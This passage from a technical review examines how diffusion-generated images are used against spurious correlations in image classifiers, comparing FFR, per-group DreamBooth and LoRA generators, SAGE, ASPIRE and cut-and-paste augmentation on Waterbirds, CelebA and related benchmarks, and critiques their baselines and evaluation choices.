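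Two-stage training also outperforms mixing. The best FFR combination scores 8.5 points higher than the best mixture on UTKFace, 14.1 points higher on CelebA-HQ and 5.5 points higher on SpuCo Animals. Qraitem and colleagues report a range of 7 to 14 points, which doesn't match their own figures for SpuCo Animals.

Most of this advantage disappears at lower bias ratios. Averaged over the three datasets, none of the three uses of generated images made a meaningful difference to GroupDRO or DFR at 95% or 97%. At 95%, resampling did best without generated images. Only ERM improved with generated images at every ratio. Waterbirds has a bias ratio of 95%, so a tie between DDB and DFR on that dataset is about what one would expect from FFR's sweep.

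### What FFR's experiments leave open

Some of the baselines at 99.9% may be weaker than they had to be because of their learning rates. On CelebA-HQ, ERM without generated images used a rate of 0.01, a hundred times GroupDRO's. Its balanced accuracy, the mean over the groups, was 57.3%, compared with 80.1% for GroupDRO and 50% for guessing. DFR, which refits the last layer of an ERM network, presumably this one, reached only 61.4%. Refitting the last layer could not restore the pretrained features if the high rate had already destroyed them.

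In the later version, Qraitem and colleagues limited the search to a range of learning rates no higher than 0.0001, but the settings they list for FFR include second-stage rates of 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁹, which are below that range. FFR also had an extra option to freeze the network's normalisation layers in the second stage.

Validation data may also have been scarce. The supplement to the later version says each group has at least ten validation images, so that worst-group estimates are "not just noise". But with ten images and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 12.6 points, so the estimate would still be mostly noise. If the smallest group has ten images, DFR may have had only ten from each group to fit its last layer. Luo and colleagues note that cutting the larger groups down to the size of the smallest adds variance, because the fit depends on which images remain.

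FFR's settings also make it unclear how much the second stage contributes. With ERM at 99.9%, the second stage used learning rates 100 to 1,000 times lower than the first. Qraitem and colleagues trained with Adam, which changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step. The fine-tuned weights therefore stay close to those learned from the generated images.

Balancing the generated images matters less than one might expect. On CelebA-HQ, Qraitem and colleagues also tried prompts that name the class but not the gender, and averaged the results over all the bias ratios:

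| Training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM, real images only | 58.9 ± 1.8% |
| FFR, prompts without gender | 77.6 ± 2.4% |
| FFR, prompts with gender | 82.3 ± 1.1% |

Four fifths of the 23-point gain remains when no attempt is made to balance the generated images. Stable Diffusion has a gender imbalance too, but it is probably much milder than the 999 to 1 ratio in the most biased training sets. Someone who doesn't know the spurious attribute could therefore still get most of the gain. Some of FFR's gain could also come from extra pretraining on faces, whatever their balance.

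Pretraining on generated images with the same skew as the real ones would test whether the gain comes from balance or from extra pretraining. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) includes this control for disease classifiers. Pretraining on skewed generated images left the network below a baseline trained only on real images, however many real images the second stage used, while pretraining on balanced ones kept it above that baseline. Extra pretraining alone was therefore not enough to beat the baseline, at least on that task.

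It is harder to establish whether the source clue causes mixtures to fail. Qraitem and colleagues made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a prediction. In a few generated images of dogs, the networks trained on mixtures relied on the generator's mistakes, such as a paw with three toes. The maps show that the networks used the source clue in those images, but they don't measure how much it lowered accuracy.

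Another of their experiments can serve as a test, although they ran it to see how FFR copes with poor images. They pixelated and blurred the generated images and added noise. This should make generated images easier to tell from photographs, so if mixtures suffer from the source clue, they should fall further behind. On UTKFace, averaged over five bias ratios, worst-group accuracy was:

| Use of generated images | As generated | Corrupted |
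|---|---|---|
| Uniform balancing | 36.5 ± 12.8% | 29.5 ± 6.7% |
| Additive balancing | 40.2 ± 10.3% | 32.9 ± 6.1% |
| FFR | 56.2 ± 3.7% | 50.6 ± 4.0% |

FFR's lead over additive balancing grew from 16.0 to 17.7 points, which is well within the noise. Perhaps the networks could already recognise the generated images, so corrupting them added nothing. Either way, the experiment gives the theory little support. A more direct test would be to show a mixture-trained network new generated landbirds on land, which it should classify as waterbirds if it has learned the clue.

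FFR also outperformed mixing when a vision transformer replaced the ResNet-50. On CelebA-HQ, the transformer scored 54.2% without generated images, 64.9% with the better mixture and 82.8% with FFR.

### Fine-tuning a generator for each group

FFR's images come from text prompts alone, and Stable Diffusion doesn't always follow them. *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* (Basu, Gupta and colleagues, AAAI 2026) reports that when prompted for a waterbird on land, Stable Diffusion put water in more than half of the images, even when "water" was listed as something to exclude. The paper adds that Waterbirds images look unnatural because the birds are pasted onto backgrounds, so even a good generated photograph differs from them.

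Their remedy is to fine-tune the generator on the training images of each group. They compare four kinds of generation:

- Prompts only, with the original Stable Diffusion.
- LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning, with one fine-tuned model per group. Each trains on as many images as the smallest group has, which is 56 on Waterbirds.
- DreamBooth, which fine-tunes the model to associate a new word with a set of example images. It uses up to 100 images from each group.
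- Clustered DreamBooth, which first divides each group into clusters of similar images and then trains one DreamBooth model per cluster. There are three clusters per group on Waterbirds, 20 on CelebA and five on UTKFace.

LoRA leaves each weight matrix W of the generator unchanged and learns a correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

Here B has only 16 columns and A only 16 rows. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, this means learning 32,000 numbers instead of a million, which makes it practical to train dozens of models.

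Clustering is meant for groups whose members have little in common. DreamBooth was designed to learn one subject from three to five pictures, but a group such as blond men varies in age, skin tone and pose. On UTKFace, a single DreamBooth model for girls produced faces from a narrow range of ages and backgrounds, and the clustered models produced more varied faces.

The classifier then trains in two stages:

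1. Generate 5,000 images for each group.
2. Score every image with CLIP and keep the best 75% of each group, or 3,750 images.
3. Train a ResNet-50 on these images.
4. Freeze its features and refit the last layer on all the real training images, drawing the classes equally often.

The score in step 2 is

α · sim(image, "Photo of a [class]") + (1 − α) · sim(image, average real image of the group)

where sim is similarity in CLIP's features and α is 0.5. The first part checks that the image shows the right class and the second that it looks like the dataset. Compared with a random choice of images, this filter adds about three points of worst-group accuracy on each dataset.

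Step 4 balances the classes but, unlike DFR, not the groups. Basu and colleagues retrain only the last layer because fine-tuning the whole network on biased images could bring the bias back, as it can in FFR without careful tuning of the second stage. Fine-tuning the generators requires the group label of every training image, the same labels that GroupDRO uses.

On the original datasets, with a bias ratio of 90% for UTKFace, the worst-group accuracies were:

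| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.7% | 47.8% | 74.3% |
| FFR, rerun | 69.5% | 68.9% | 67.4% |
| Prompts only | 74.6 ± 2.9% | 76.4 ± 1.3% | 62.0 ± 3.9% |
| LoRA | 86.5 ± 3.8% | 82.3 ± 1.5% | 68.6 ± 3.9% |
| DreamBooth | 89.3 ± 0.8% | 82.1 ± 0.0% | 57.9 ± 3.9% |
| Clustered DreamBooth | 88.1 ± 0.9% | 84.1 ± 0.6% | 76.0 ± 1.2% |
| GroupDRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 81.6% |
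| SELF | 93.0% | 83.9% | 65.9% |

On Waterbirds, fine-tuning the generator with DreamBooth beats plain prompts by 15 points. But the best generative method trails the best baseline on every dataset, by 3.7 points on Waterbirds, 4.8 on CelebA and 5.6 on UTKFace. On UTKFace, three of the four generative methods also do worse than ERM.

The comparison is slightly uneven. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the GroupDRO and SELF scores are identical to those Sagawa and colleagues and LaBonte and colleagues published, so they probably include those papers' tuning on group-labelled validation data. Basu and colleagues used one learning rate, weight decay and batch size throughout, without searching for better values. A search might have closed part of the gap.

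The 89.3% for DreamBooth on Waterbirds may be slightly high. A separate comparison lists it for 5,000 generated images in total, while the setup described above produces 20,000, for which the comparison lists 88.3%. But accuracy doesn't change by much more than a point for either form of DreamBooth between 5,000 and 20,000 images, and there is no consistent trend.

Outside the main comparison, Basu and colleagues got a better result on CelebA by fine-tuning the whole network on group-balanced real images after the generated ones. Worst-group accuracy rose to 88.8 ± 1.3%, which ties with GroupDRO. This second stage amounts to group subsampling, which alone reached 85.6 ± 2.3% in experiments by Idrissi and colleagues. The generated images may account for the remaining three points, but the two studies tuned their networks differently, and the difference corresponds to only five or six test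 images of blond men.

### Are two stages better than one?

Basu and colleagues also measured accuracy after the first stage, before the classifier had trained on any real images from the dataset. With Clustered DreamBooth:

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated images only | 87.4% | 83.9% | 66.9% |
| Generated, then last layer on real images | 88.1% | 84.1% | 76.0% |
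| All real and generated images in one stage | 77.9% | 48.3% | 74.8% |
| Group-balanced mixture in one stage | 79.1% | 46.7% | 70.4% |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, the second stage, which trains on real images, adds less than one point to worst-group accuracy. Nearly all of the classifier's worst-group accuracy therefore comes from the generated images, though their generator was trained on the real ones. Mixing real images into the first stage lowers worst-group accuracy by 8 to 10 points on Waterbirds and by 36 or 37 on CelebA. On UTKFace, mixing works better than generated images alone and nearly matches the two-stage score in one case.

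The first mixture fails on CelebA because it combines 162,770 real images with only about 15,000 generated ones, so blond men still make up just 2.9% of the data. Training on it is close to ordinary ERM, which gets 47.8% worst-group accuracy.

A source shortcut could explain the second mixture's 46.7%. If generated images supply most of the blond men and real images supply most of the other men, then "real and male" still predicts that a person isn't blond. Lack of balance cannot explain the result, because balancing the groups with real images alone gives more than 84% on CelebA. The 46.7% result is better evidence for Qraitem and colleagues' argument than their theorem is.

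Mixing still has settings to choose, most obviously how often each kind of image appears. *Data Factory with Minimal Human Effort Using VLMs* (2025) fills each place in a mini-batch with a generated image with probability α and a real one otherwise, a common way to keep either kind from dominating. On CelebA, α = 0.9 would roughly reverse the proportions of the first mixture.

DDB's results suggest that mixing generated and real images can work with the right weights. With 90% or more of the weight on generated images, DDB reaches worst-group accuracy of 93.0% on Waterbirds and 85.8% on CelebA, higher than Clustered DreamBooth with two-stage training. DDB's generated images are edited photographs, so they may also be harder to distinguish from real ones.

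Refitting the last layer on balanced real images can also improve a model trained on a mixture of real and generated images. On Waterbirds, it raised SYNAuG's worst-group accuracy from 79.9% to 92.9%. A fair test of two-stage training would refit the last layer of the mixture-trained model as well.

### What happens with five minority images

At a bias ratio of 99.9%, one training image in a thousand breaks the usual link between class and spurious attribute. In a dataset the size of Waterbirds, that is about five images out of 4,795, perhaps two of waterbirds on land and three of landbirds on water. The original Waterbirds has 240 such images.

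To give these five images half of the total weight, each has to count 958 times as much as a majority image. The effective sample size measures what such weights cost:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

If the minority and majority groups each get half of the total weight, the effective sample size is 4ab/(a + b), where a is the number of minority images and b the number of majority images. This is 912 for the original Waterbirds and 20 with only five minority images. In the second case, an average over the 4,795 weighted images is about as uncertain as an average over 20 equally weighted ones.

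The gradient shows the limitation more directly. When the last layer trains with the usual loss, the minority images contribute

Σ wᵢ · (pᵢ − yᵢ) · φ(xᵢ)

where φ(xᵢ) is the list of 2,048 features that a ResNet-50 computes for image i, pᵢ is the predicted probability of a waterbird, and yᵢ is 1 for a waterbird and 0 for a landbird. Whatever the weights, the sum combines the same five lists, so these images can move the layer in at most five independent directions out of 2,048. If both waterbirds on land are gulls, larger weights put more emphasis on gulls but add no ducks. Generated images can add ducks, provided that the generator knows how to draw them.

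Basu and colleagues had too few minority images to fine-tune a generator, so they used the models fine-tuned on the majority groups and changed the prompt. A model trained on waterbirds on water generated the waterbirds on land, and one trained on blond women generated the blond men. For the DreamBooth models, leaving the learned word out of the prompt gave more accurate images. The new minority images therefore draw on the birds in the majority groups as well as on Stable Diffusion's original training.

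Worst-group accuracy at 99.9% was:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 29.0% | 31.7% | 31.0% |
| GroupDRO | 23.5% | 27.2% | 30.5% |
| SELF | 25.5% | 45.6% | 0.6% |
| FFR, rerun | 57.3% | 22.8% | 55.0% |
| Prompts only | 69.9 ± 0.7% | 77.1 ± 0.4% | 67.8 ± 1.3% |
| LoRA | 61.5 ± 0.4% | 73.5 ± 2.8% | 64.5 ± 2.6% |
| DreamBooth | 82.4 ± 0.3% | 78.8 ± 0.2% | 66.9 ± 2.6% |
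| Clustered DreamBooth | 84.2 ± 0.5% | 81.8 ± 0.4% | 60.5 ± 1.2% |

The order has reversed, and the best generative method now beats the best baseline by 55.2 points on Waterbirds, 36.2 on CelebA and 36.8 on UTKFace.

Part of the reason is that the real images hardly affect the generative scores. With plain prompts, the generator uses nothing from the training set, so it makes the same kind of images at every bias ratio. Only the filtering of those images and the refitting of the last layer differ between ratios. On UTKFace, plain prompts even score higher on the more biased data (67.8%) than on the less biased data (62.0%).

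Blond men are the only minority group in the original CelebA data, but in the 99.9% version non-blond women are a minority too, so gender predicts hair colour almost perfectly. If Basu and colleagues made this version by discarding images, about 23 blond men and 67 non-blond women would remain. The drop in the baselines' accuracy therefore probably reflects a harder task as well as fewer blond men.

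At this ratio, some of the clustered models' images for girls in UTKFace were grey, some showed boys, and some looked nothing like the dataset. The filter cannot compare them with an average real image of the group when the group has almost no real images. Basu and colleagues also add a contrastive term to the loss, which trains the network to give similar features to images of the same class. Without this term, the score drops from 60.5% to 49.6%. ERM and GroupDRO were trained without it, so some of the lead on UTKFace comes from the loss rather than the images.

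The second stage also becomes more sensitive to how much of the network is updated. Basu and colleagues pretrained a network on the Clustered DreamBooth images and then ran GroupDRO on the real ones. Worst-group accuracy rose from 23.5% with GroupDRO alone to 81.8% on Waterbirds, and from 27.2% to 64.4% on CelebA. But retraining only the last layer after pretraining gave 81.8% on CelebA. Updating the whole network on such biased data apparently undid much of the benefit of pretraining, even with GroupDRO.

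### How good are the baselines at 99.9%?

All the tasks in the last table have two classes, so random guessing would give a worst-group accuracy of about 50%. Every baseline scores below that, so anyone choosing settings by a reliable worst-group score would have rejected all of these networks. SELF's 0.6% on UTKFace means that it misclassifies almost every image in one group, which looks more like a failed run than the limit of the method.

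GroupDRO also falls below ERM on all three datasets, by 5.5 points on Waterbirds. But in Qraitem and colleagues' experiments, GroupDRO beat ERM at a 99.9% bias ratio by 17.4 points on UTKFace, 17.6 on CelebA-HQ and 4.7 on SpuCo Animals. They searched over learning rates at each bias ratio. Basu and colleagues ran the baselines with the original authors' code but describe no new search for settings on the more biased data. Settings that suit 56 waterbirds on land may not suit two, which a network can memorise even more easily.

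SELF fell from 93.0% to 25.5% on Waterbirds, probably because the held-out images in this experiment were as skewed as the training set, though something else may have gone wrong. With the standard Waterbirds validation set, LaBonte and colleagues reached 91.1% even when they fine-tuned the last layer on randomly chosen images. More biased training should not ruin the features completely. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network with every bird on its usual background, it still classified 94% of the worst group correctly once they had removed the backgrounds.

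The most informative baseline would be DFR with a balanced real validation set, which Qraitem and colleagues include but Basu and colleagues don't. At 99.9% imbalance, DFR beat ERM by 29.3 points on UTKFace, 20.0 on CelebA-HQ and 50.0 on SpuCo Animals, and FFR followed by DFR added at least another 20 points on each. These are the best available figures for what generated images add under extreme imbalance, but they may overstate the gain because the validation groups were small and DFR's features on CelebA-HQ were trained with a high learning rate.

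Giving DFR a large balanced validation set, however, would make the comparison unfair to generation. The standard Waterbirds validation set contains 133 images of waterbirds on land. Someone who has those images doesn't really have a dataset with a bias ratio of 99.9%, and could have put some of them in the training set. If the 1,199 validation images were as skewed as the training data, about one would come from a minority group. That is too few to refit a balanced last layer or tune GroupDRO, so the baselines' poor scores are partly realistic.

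The reversal is therefore probably real, but a lead of 55 points on Waterbirds probably exaggerates it. It is unclear how many real minority images it would take to cancel the lead. On the original CelebA, LaBonte and colleagues got about three quarters of the gain from last-layer retraining with 23 images of blond men, about as many as the 99.9% version would contain, but their features came from a network that had trained on far more. An experiment could refit the last layer of a network trained on the 99.9% version of Waterbirds with 5, 20 and 60 real images of waterbirds on land, and give the same images to the generator, to find how many real images make generation no longer worth the effort.

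## Generated images as the data for last-layer retraining

DFR needs held-out real images with group labels, which many datasets don't have, so SAGE generates a substitute. Luo and colleagues use one image generator twice, first to enlarge the training set and then to make a small balanced set for retraining the last layer. They tested each use separately, so we can work out how much each contributes.

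### How SAGE decides what to generate

SAGE relies on images with the same spurious attribute lying close together in CLIP's features, so that clusters can stand in for groups. It uses only the training images:

1. Compute each image's CLIP features and cluster them separately within each class.
2. Add one new word per cluster to Stable Diffusion's vocabulary.
3. Fine-tune Stable Diffusion with LoRA on prompts of the form "a photo of [class], [cluster word]", learning the words at the same time.
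4. Within each class, merge clusters whose words have ended up nearly the same.
5. Generate as many images as the training set has, mostly from rare clusters, and train a ResNet-50 on real and generated images with ERM.
6. Generate a second, much smaller set with the same number of images from every merged cluster, and refit the last layer on it.

One fine-tuned generator serves all the clusters, whereas Clustered DreamBooth needs one for each.

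The clustering method, affinity propagation, doesn't need the number of clusters set in advance. It groups images around exemplars, which are images that represent those near them. For each image i and candidate exemplar k, it repeatedly updates two numbers. The first, r(i, k), measures how well k suits i compared with other candidates, and the second, a(i, k), measures how much evidence the other images give that k is a good exemplar. The method then assigns i to the candidate with the highest sum of the two. On CelebA, comparing every pair of images would take too much memory, so Luo and colleagues cluster 10,000 widely spread images from each class and assign the rest to the nearest exemplar.

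Clustering the training and validation images together for analysis gave 180 clusters on Waterbirds, 1,089 on CelebA and 113 on MetaShift. The sizes of the balanced sets imply that the method ends up with only 39, 47 and 22 merged clusters.

In step 5, the probability of generating an image with cluster word k is

P(k) = (1/|G|) · N(G)⁻¹ / Σ N(G′)⁻¹

where G is the merged cluster that contains the word, |G| is its number of words, N(G) is its number of training images, and the sum covers all merged clusters. Suppose a dataset has three merged clusters of 1,000, 100 and 25 images. On average, SAGE generates 22, 221 and 882 images for them, which brings the totals to 1,022, 321 and 907.

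Merging matters because this rule is sensitive to how the clustering divides similar images. If the cluster of 100 were split into two clusters of 50, their combined weight without merging would be 2/50 instead of 1/100, four times as much.

### Do the clusters find the minority groups?

Luo and colleagues check the clusters by their purity, the share of images whose spurious attribute is the most common one in their cluster. A useful comparison is the purity of a single cluster per class:

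| Dataset | SAGE's clusters | One cluster per class |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 93.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 98.2% | 58.0% |
| MetaShift | 72.5% | 63.2% |

The CelebA clusters separate men from women very well. On MetaShift, with about ten images per cluster, even random clusters would score somewhat above 63%.

High purity doesn't guarantee that rare groups have their own clusters. About 3,300 of the 182,637 CelebA images differ from the majority of their cluster, which is more than the 1,569 blond men. Every blond man could be in a cluster of blond women without purity falling below 98%. The evidence is better on Waterbirds, where Luo and colleagues show images of birds on unusual backgrounds, generated from two clusters of 25 training images each.

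A group needs at least a few real images to form a cluster. The shelf version of MetaShift has no training images of cats on benches, and because SAGE clusters each class separately, SAGE has no word for that group. It therefore can't break the link between animal and furniture on this dataset, so any gain must come from something else, perhaps more varied images of each animal.

### Dividing the gain between the two uses

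These are the worst-group accuracies with neither use, each use alone, and both:

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on real images | 73.2% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
| Generated training images added, no refit | 77.5% | 49.8% | 70.3% |
| Real training images, last layer refitted on generated ones | 88.6% | 82.6% | 73.4% |
| Both (SAGE) | 89.5% | 85.7% | 79.1% |

The contribution of each use depends on which one comes first:

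| Contribution in points | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated training images, added first | 4.3 | 5.2 | 6.1 |
| Refit, added second | 12.0 | 35.9 | 8.8 |
| Refit, added first | 15.4 | 38.0 | 9.2 |
| Generated training images, added second | 0.9 | 3.1 | 5.7 |

In either order, the refit accounts for 74% to 94% of the gain on Waterbirds, 87% to 92% on CelebA, and about 60% on MetaShift.

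The order matters most on Waterbirds, where the generated training images add 4.3 points before the refit but only 0.9 after it. Training on them changes both the features and the last layer, but the refit discards that last layer, so the 0.9 points come from better features. The gain after the refit is 3.1 points on CelebA and 5.7 on MetaShift. The three gains correspond to about six waterbirds, six blond men and eleven cats in the test sets, so only the MetaShift gain amounts to much more than a few photographs.

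The scores without a refit come from a single seed. ERM's standard deviation over three runs is 4.2 points on Waterbirds and 3.3 on MetaShift, so one lucky run could produce much of the 4.3- or 6.1-point gain. The ERM scores in this ablation are identical to the three-run averages in the main results, so Luo and colleagues may have compared single runs on the generated images with an averaged baseline.

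They also tried unmodified Stable Diffusion with the prompt "a photo of [class]", generating the same number of images. With these generic images, worst-group accuracy fell 2.7 points to 70.5% on Waterbirds and 0.5 points to 44.1% on CelebA, but rose 1.4 points to 65.6% on MetaShift. It was 5 to 7 points higher with SAGE's training images than with the generic ones.

Luo and colleagues attribute their result to targeting rare clusters, but they also fine-tuned their generator on the dataset, so its images probably look more like the test images. They did not try giving more weight to the real images in rare clusters, which would use the same clusters without generating anything.

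### Is a generated set as good as a real one?

For comparison, Luo and colleagues also refitted the last layer on group-balanced real validation images. Their scores are lower than the published ones for DFR:

| Images used for the refit | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, run by Luo and colleagues | 89.7% | 62.8% | 69.5% |
| Real, published DFR scores | 92.9% | 88.3% | 72.8% |
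| Generated, best of three set sizes | 88.6% | 82.6% | 73.4% |

On CelebA, the paper's own comparison gives a worst-group accuracy of 82.6% with generated images and 62.8% with real ones, but the published DFR score is 88.3%. The paper attributes its low real-image score partly to leaving out two parts of standard DFR, the repeated subsampling and the L1 penalty. It also suggests that balancing many small clusters works better than balancing four broad groups.

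Kirichenko and colleagues tested each omission separately. On CelebA, using a single subsample still gave 85%, and leaving out the penalty gave 86.0%. Both results are well above 62.8%, although combining the omissions could lower accuracy by more than the sum of the two separate drops.

In a more closely matched experiment, they trained the last layer with stochastic gradient descent for ten epochs on the whole validation set, drawing from each group equally often. This gave 89.2% on Waterbirds and 67.7% on CelebA, similar to the 89.7% and 62.8% in SAGE's comparison. The optimiser and its settings may therefore explain much of the drop, though the two experiments balance the groups differently.

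Whatever the cause, the 19.8-point lead on CelebA reflects the weak baseline more than the value of generated images. But the generated sets were also at a disadvantage, because the same simplified refit had to fit 2,048 features to at most 752 images. In Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments, adding the L1 penalty raised DFR's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 87.7% to 92.9%. The penalty might help with generated images too, so the 5.7-point deficit on CelebA could be an overestimate.

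### How did they choose the size of the generated set?

The generated scores above are each the best of three. Luo and colleagues varied the number of images per merged cluster, using 8, 12 and 16 on Waterbirds and CelebA, and 2, 4 and 6 on MetaShift:

| Dataset | Smallest set | Middle set | Largest set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 84.1% (312 images) | 88.6% (468) | 85.9% (624) |
| CelebA | 80.2% (376 images) | 82.6% (564) | 79.5% (752) |
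| MetaShift | 62.6% (44 images) | 68.5% (88) | 73.4% (132) |

They give no rule for choosing between these sizes and don't state which one the full method uses. The method doesn't use the benchmarks' validation sets, and they report accuracies for the different sizes only on test images. If they used the best size from this table in the full method, they chose it partly from test scores, which would make the main results slightly too high.

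Picking one of the three sizes at random gives an expected score of 86.2% on Waterbirds, 80.8% on CelebA and 68.2% on MetaShift, which is 2 to 5 points below the best scores. The middle size scores highest on Waterbirds and CelebA, which is hard to explain except by chance. On MetaShift, accuracy is still rising at the largest size, so a larger set might do better. The smallest set scores below ERM's 64.2% on MetaShift, although Luo and colleagues write that generated validation data consistently brings substantial gains over ERM.

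This also affects how much of the gain comes from the generated training images. On MetaShift, the full method scores 79.1% and the refit alone scores 73.4%, a difference of 5.7 points. If the first score is typical but the second is high by chance, the images contribute more than that. Using the refit's average of 68.2% instead, they would contribute 10.9 points.

### Alternatives without group labels or a generator

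SAGE's advantage over DFR is that it needs no group labels, so it should also beat simpler methods that don't need them. Luo and colleagues compare it with two such methods, MaskTune and DISC. MaskTune hides the image regions that a trained network relies on most, then fine-tunes the network on what remains. DISC looks for concepts whose link to the class is unstable and changes the training data to weaken their influence. DISC scores higher than MaskTune on Waterbirds (88.7%) and MetaShift (73.5%), and SAGE beats it by 0.8 and 5.6 points. Of the two, only MaskTune has a score on CelebA (78.0%), and SAGE beats it by 7.7 points.

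Luo and colleagues did not test class-balanced last-layer retraining on real images. LaBonte and colleagues did, and their best of four splits of the training data gave a worst-group accuracy of 77.4% on Waterbirds and 73.0% on CelebA. SAGE's refit on generated images, without the generated training images, scores 11.2 and 9.6 points higher. The gaps are 8.8 and 7.8 points if SAGE's results are averaged over the three set sizes instead of taken from the best one. LaBonte and colleagues, unlike Luo and colleagues, started from features trained with balanced classes, but they found that this makes little difference after class-balanced last-layer retraining.

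These differences are the best evidence that the generated set is useful, but they combine the effects of clustering and generation. To separate them, one could fill the balanced set with real training images, for example 12 from each merged cluster.

Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer on group-balanced images from the training set itself and got worst-group accuracies of 90.2% on Waterbirds and 80.7% on CelebA. SAGE's generated sets got 88.6% and 82.6%, so reused real images do about as well when the groups are balanced. To reuse real images this way, SAGE would have to rely on imperfect clusters instead of true group labels, and its rare clusters may not contain enough images.

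Generated images may have one advantage over reused training images. A network has already fitted its training images, so their features differ from those of new images of the same kind. Kirichenko and colleagues illustrated this by removing the minority groups from the first stage of training and using them only to retrain the last layer. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 80.7% to 89.0%, even though the network had learned its features without any blond men. On Waterbirds, it hardly changed, at 89.9%. Generated images are also new to the network, so they might bring some of this benefit if they are not too close to the originals.

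Every image in SAGE's balanced set is generated, so the refitted last layer can't use traces of the generator to predict the class, as it might if the set mixed real and generated images. The layer still has to work on real photographs, which may look different from the generated ones.

### ASPIRE

*ASPIRE* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2023) also generates images for last-layer retraining, but adds them to real ones. The generated images appear to help when compared with the paper's own baseline, but not when compared with the published scores for DFR alone.

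ASPIRE looks for spurious features by editing training images that an ERM network classifies correctly. A captioning model describes each image, and GPT-4 lists the objects and the background in the caption. Image editors then remove one object at a time or replace the background. If the network's prediction becomes wrong, the missing feature was probably a shortcut. ASPIRE collects the edited images for the three most frequent shortcuts in each class, adapts Stable Diffusion to these images with textual inversion, and generates new images without those shortcuts.

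The generated images join the data used in the last stage of training, which for DFR is the balanced set for the refit. Worst-group accuracy was:

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.4% | 43.4% |
| ERM with ASPIRE's images | 78.7% | 50.5% |
| DFR | 81.7% | 80.5% |
| DFR with ASPIRE's images | 85.3% | 85.5% |

ASPIRE's generated images raise worst-group accuracy by 4.3 points on Waterbirds and 7.1 on CelebA without last-layer retraining (DFR), and by 3.6 and 5.0 points with it. DFR adds 7.3 points on Waterbirds and 37.1 on CelebA without the generated images, and 6.6 and 35.0 with them. As with SAGE, most of the gain on CelebA comes from retraining the last layer.

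The DFR baselines are low partly because Ghosh and colleagues refit the last layer on training images rather than validation images. Their 80.5% on CelebA is close to the 80.7% that Kirichenko and colleagues got that way, so the 5-point gain there is over a reasonable baseline. On Waterbirds, however, Kirichenko and colleagues got 90.2%, which is 8.5 points above the ASPIRE paper's baseline and 4.9 points above its score with generated images.

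Even on CelebA, part of the gain may come from the change in group balance rather than from new images. Ghosh and colleagues describe a refitting set with equal numbers of majority and minority images, then add as many generated minority images as there are real minority images in the training set. If the refitting set started with all the real minority images, two thirds of it would then show minority groups. Adding copies of the real minority images would shift the balance in the same way, but the paper doesn't test this. The number of generated images also depends on group labels, so ASPIRE followed by ERM uses some group information.

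Targeting spurious features accounts for about half of ASPIRE's gain. Ghosh and colleagues tried an earlier generative method that doesn't remove these features. Combined with DFR, it reached 83.1% on Waterbirds and 83.4% on CelebA, so ASPIRE's targeting adds about two points on each dataset. In a separate ablation, training on the edited images without generating new ones lowered worst-group accuracy from 71.8% to 65.8%, averaged over four datasets.

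ASPIRE adds less to methods that already do well. With GroupDRO, it gains 1.4 points on Waterbirds and 1.2 on CelebA, which is about nine more waterbirds and two more blond men classified correctly. The GroupDRO baselines are identical to the scores that Kirichenko and colleagues list, so Ghosh and colleagues probably copied them from earlier work and ran only the version with generated images. If so, any difference in training setup between the two runs would also affect the gain.

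ASPIRE's largest gain is on Hard ImageNet, which has 15 classes and no minority images in its training set. ASPIRE raises ERM's worst-group accuracy there by 37.5 points, from 12.6% to 50.1%. But GroupDRO reaches 65.6% without generated images, and adding them raises it by only 1.8 points, to 67.4%. It isn't clear what groups GroupDRO used, since the dataset has no group labels.

### How many labels does a generated set replace?

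SAGE substitutes for group-labelled validation data, so its value depends on what those labels would cost. Only a few labels may be needed. Ghosal and Li's PG-DRO roughly matches SAGE on Waterbirds with 60 labelled validation images, and beats it by 3.7 points on CelebA with about 1,000.

If the spurious attribute is known and easy to see, labelling it takes much less work than generating images and is at least as accurate. Someone could label the backgrounds of 60 bird photographs in a few minutes. SAGE, by contrast, fine-tunes Stable Diffusion for 100 epochs, which on CelebA means about two million updates on two graphics cards, and then generates another 162,770 images.

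SAGE makes more sense when nobody knows which attribute to label, or when the attribute is too sensitive to record. DFR and PG-DRO can't be used in those cases, so SAGE should be compared with class balancing, MaskTune and DISC. It clearly beats class balancing and MaskTune on CelebA, where DISC has no reported score, but on Waterbirds its lead over DISC is only about five correctly classified birds.

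## Real images as another source of minority examples

Minority examples, such as a cat on a park bench, can come from real photographs instead of a diffusion model. Someone could paste a real cat onto a photograph of a bench, pair real photographs that differ mainly in their background, or search the web for the missing picture. These methods are useful controls because only the improvement beyond what they achieve should be credited to the generator.

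### Cutting and pasting

Hosseini Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Decompose-and-Compose*, make new minority images by combining parts of two training images:

1. Train a network with ERM and select the images with the lowest loss, most of which belong to majority groups.
2. Score each pixel of these images by how much it contributes to the prediction.
3. Cover the lowest-scoring 20% of the pixels, then 40%, and so on, and stop where the loss starts to rise steeply. The pixels still visible are the part that the network needs.
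4. Paste this part onto an image from the other class, after removing the corresponding part there.
5. Retrain the last layer on the original and the combined images.

If x₁ is the first image and x₂ the second, and the masks m₁ and m₂ are 1 on the parts that the network needs, the combined image is

x̂ = m₁ · x₁ + (1 − m₁) · (1 − m₂) · x₂ + (1 − m₁) · m₂ · b

where b is the average colour of the mini-batch. A gull from the sea ends up in a forest, with a flat patch where the woodpecker used to be, and keeps the label "waterbird". The last layer minimises the ordinary loss plus α times the loss on the combined images, with α between 1 and 10.

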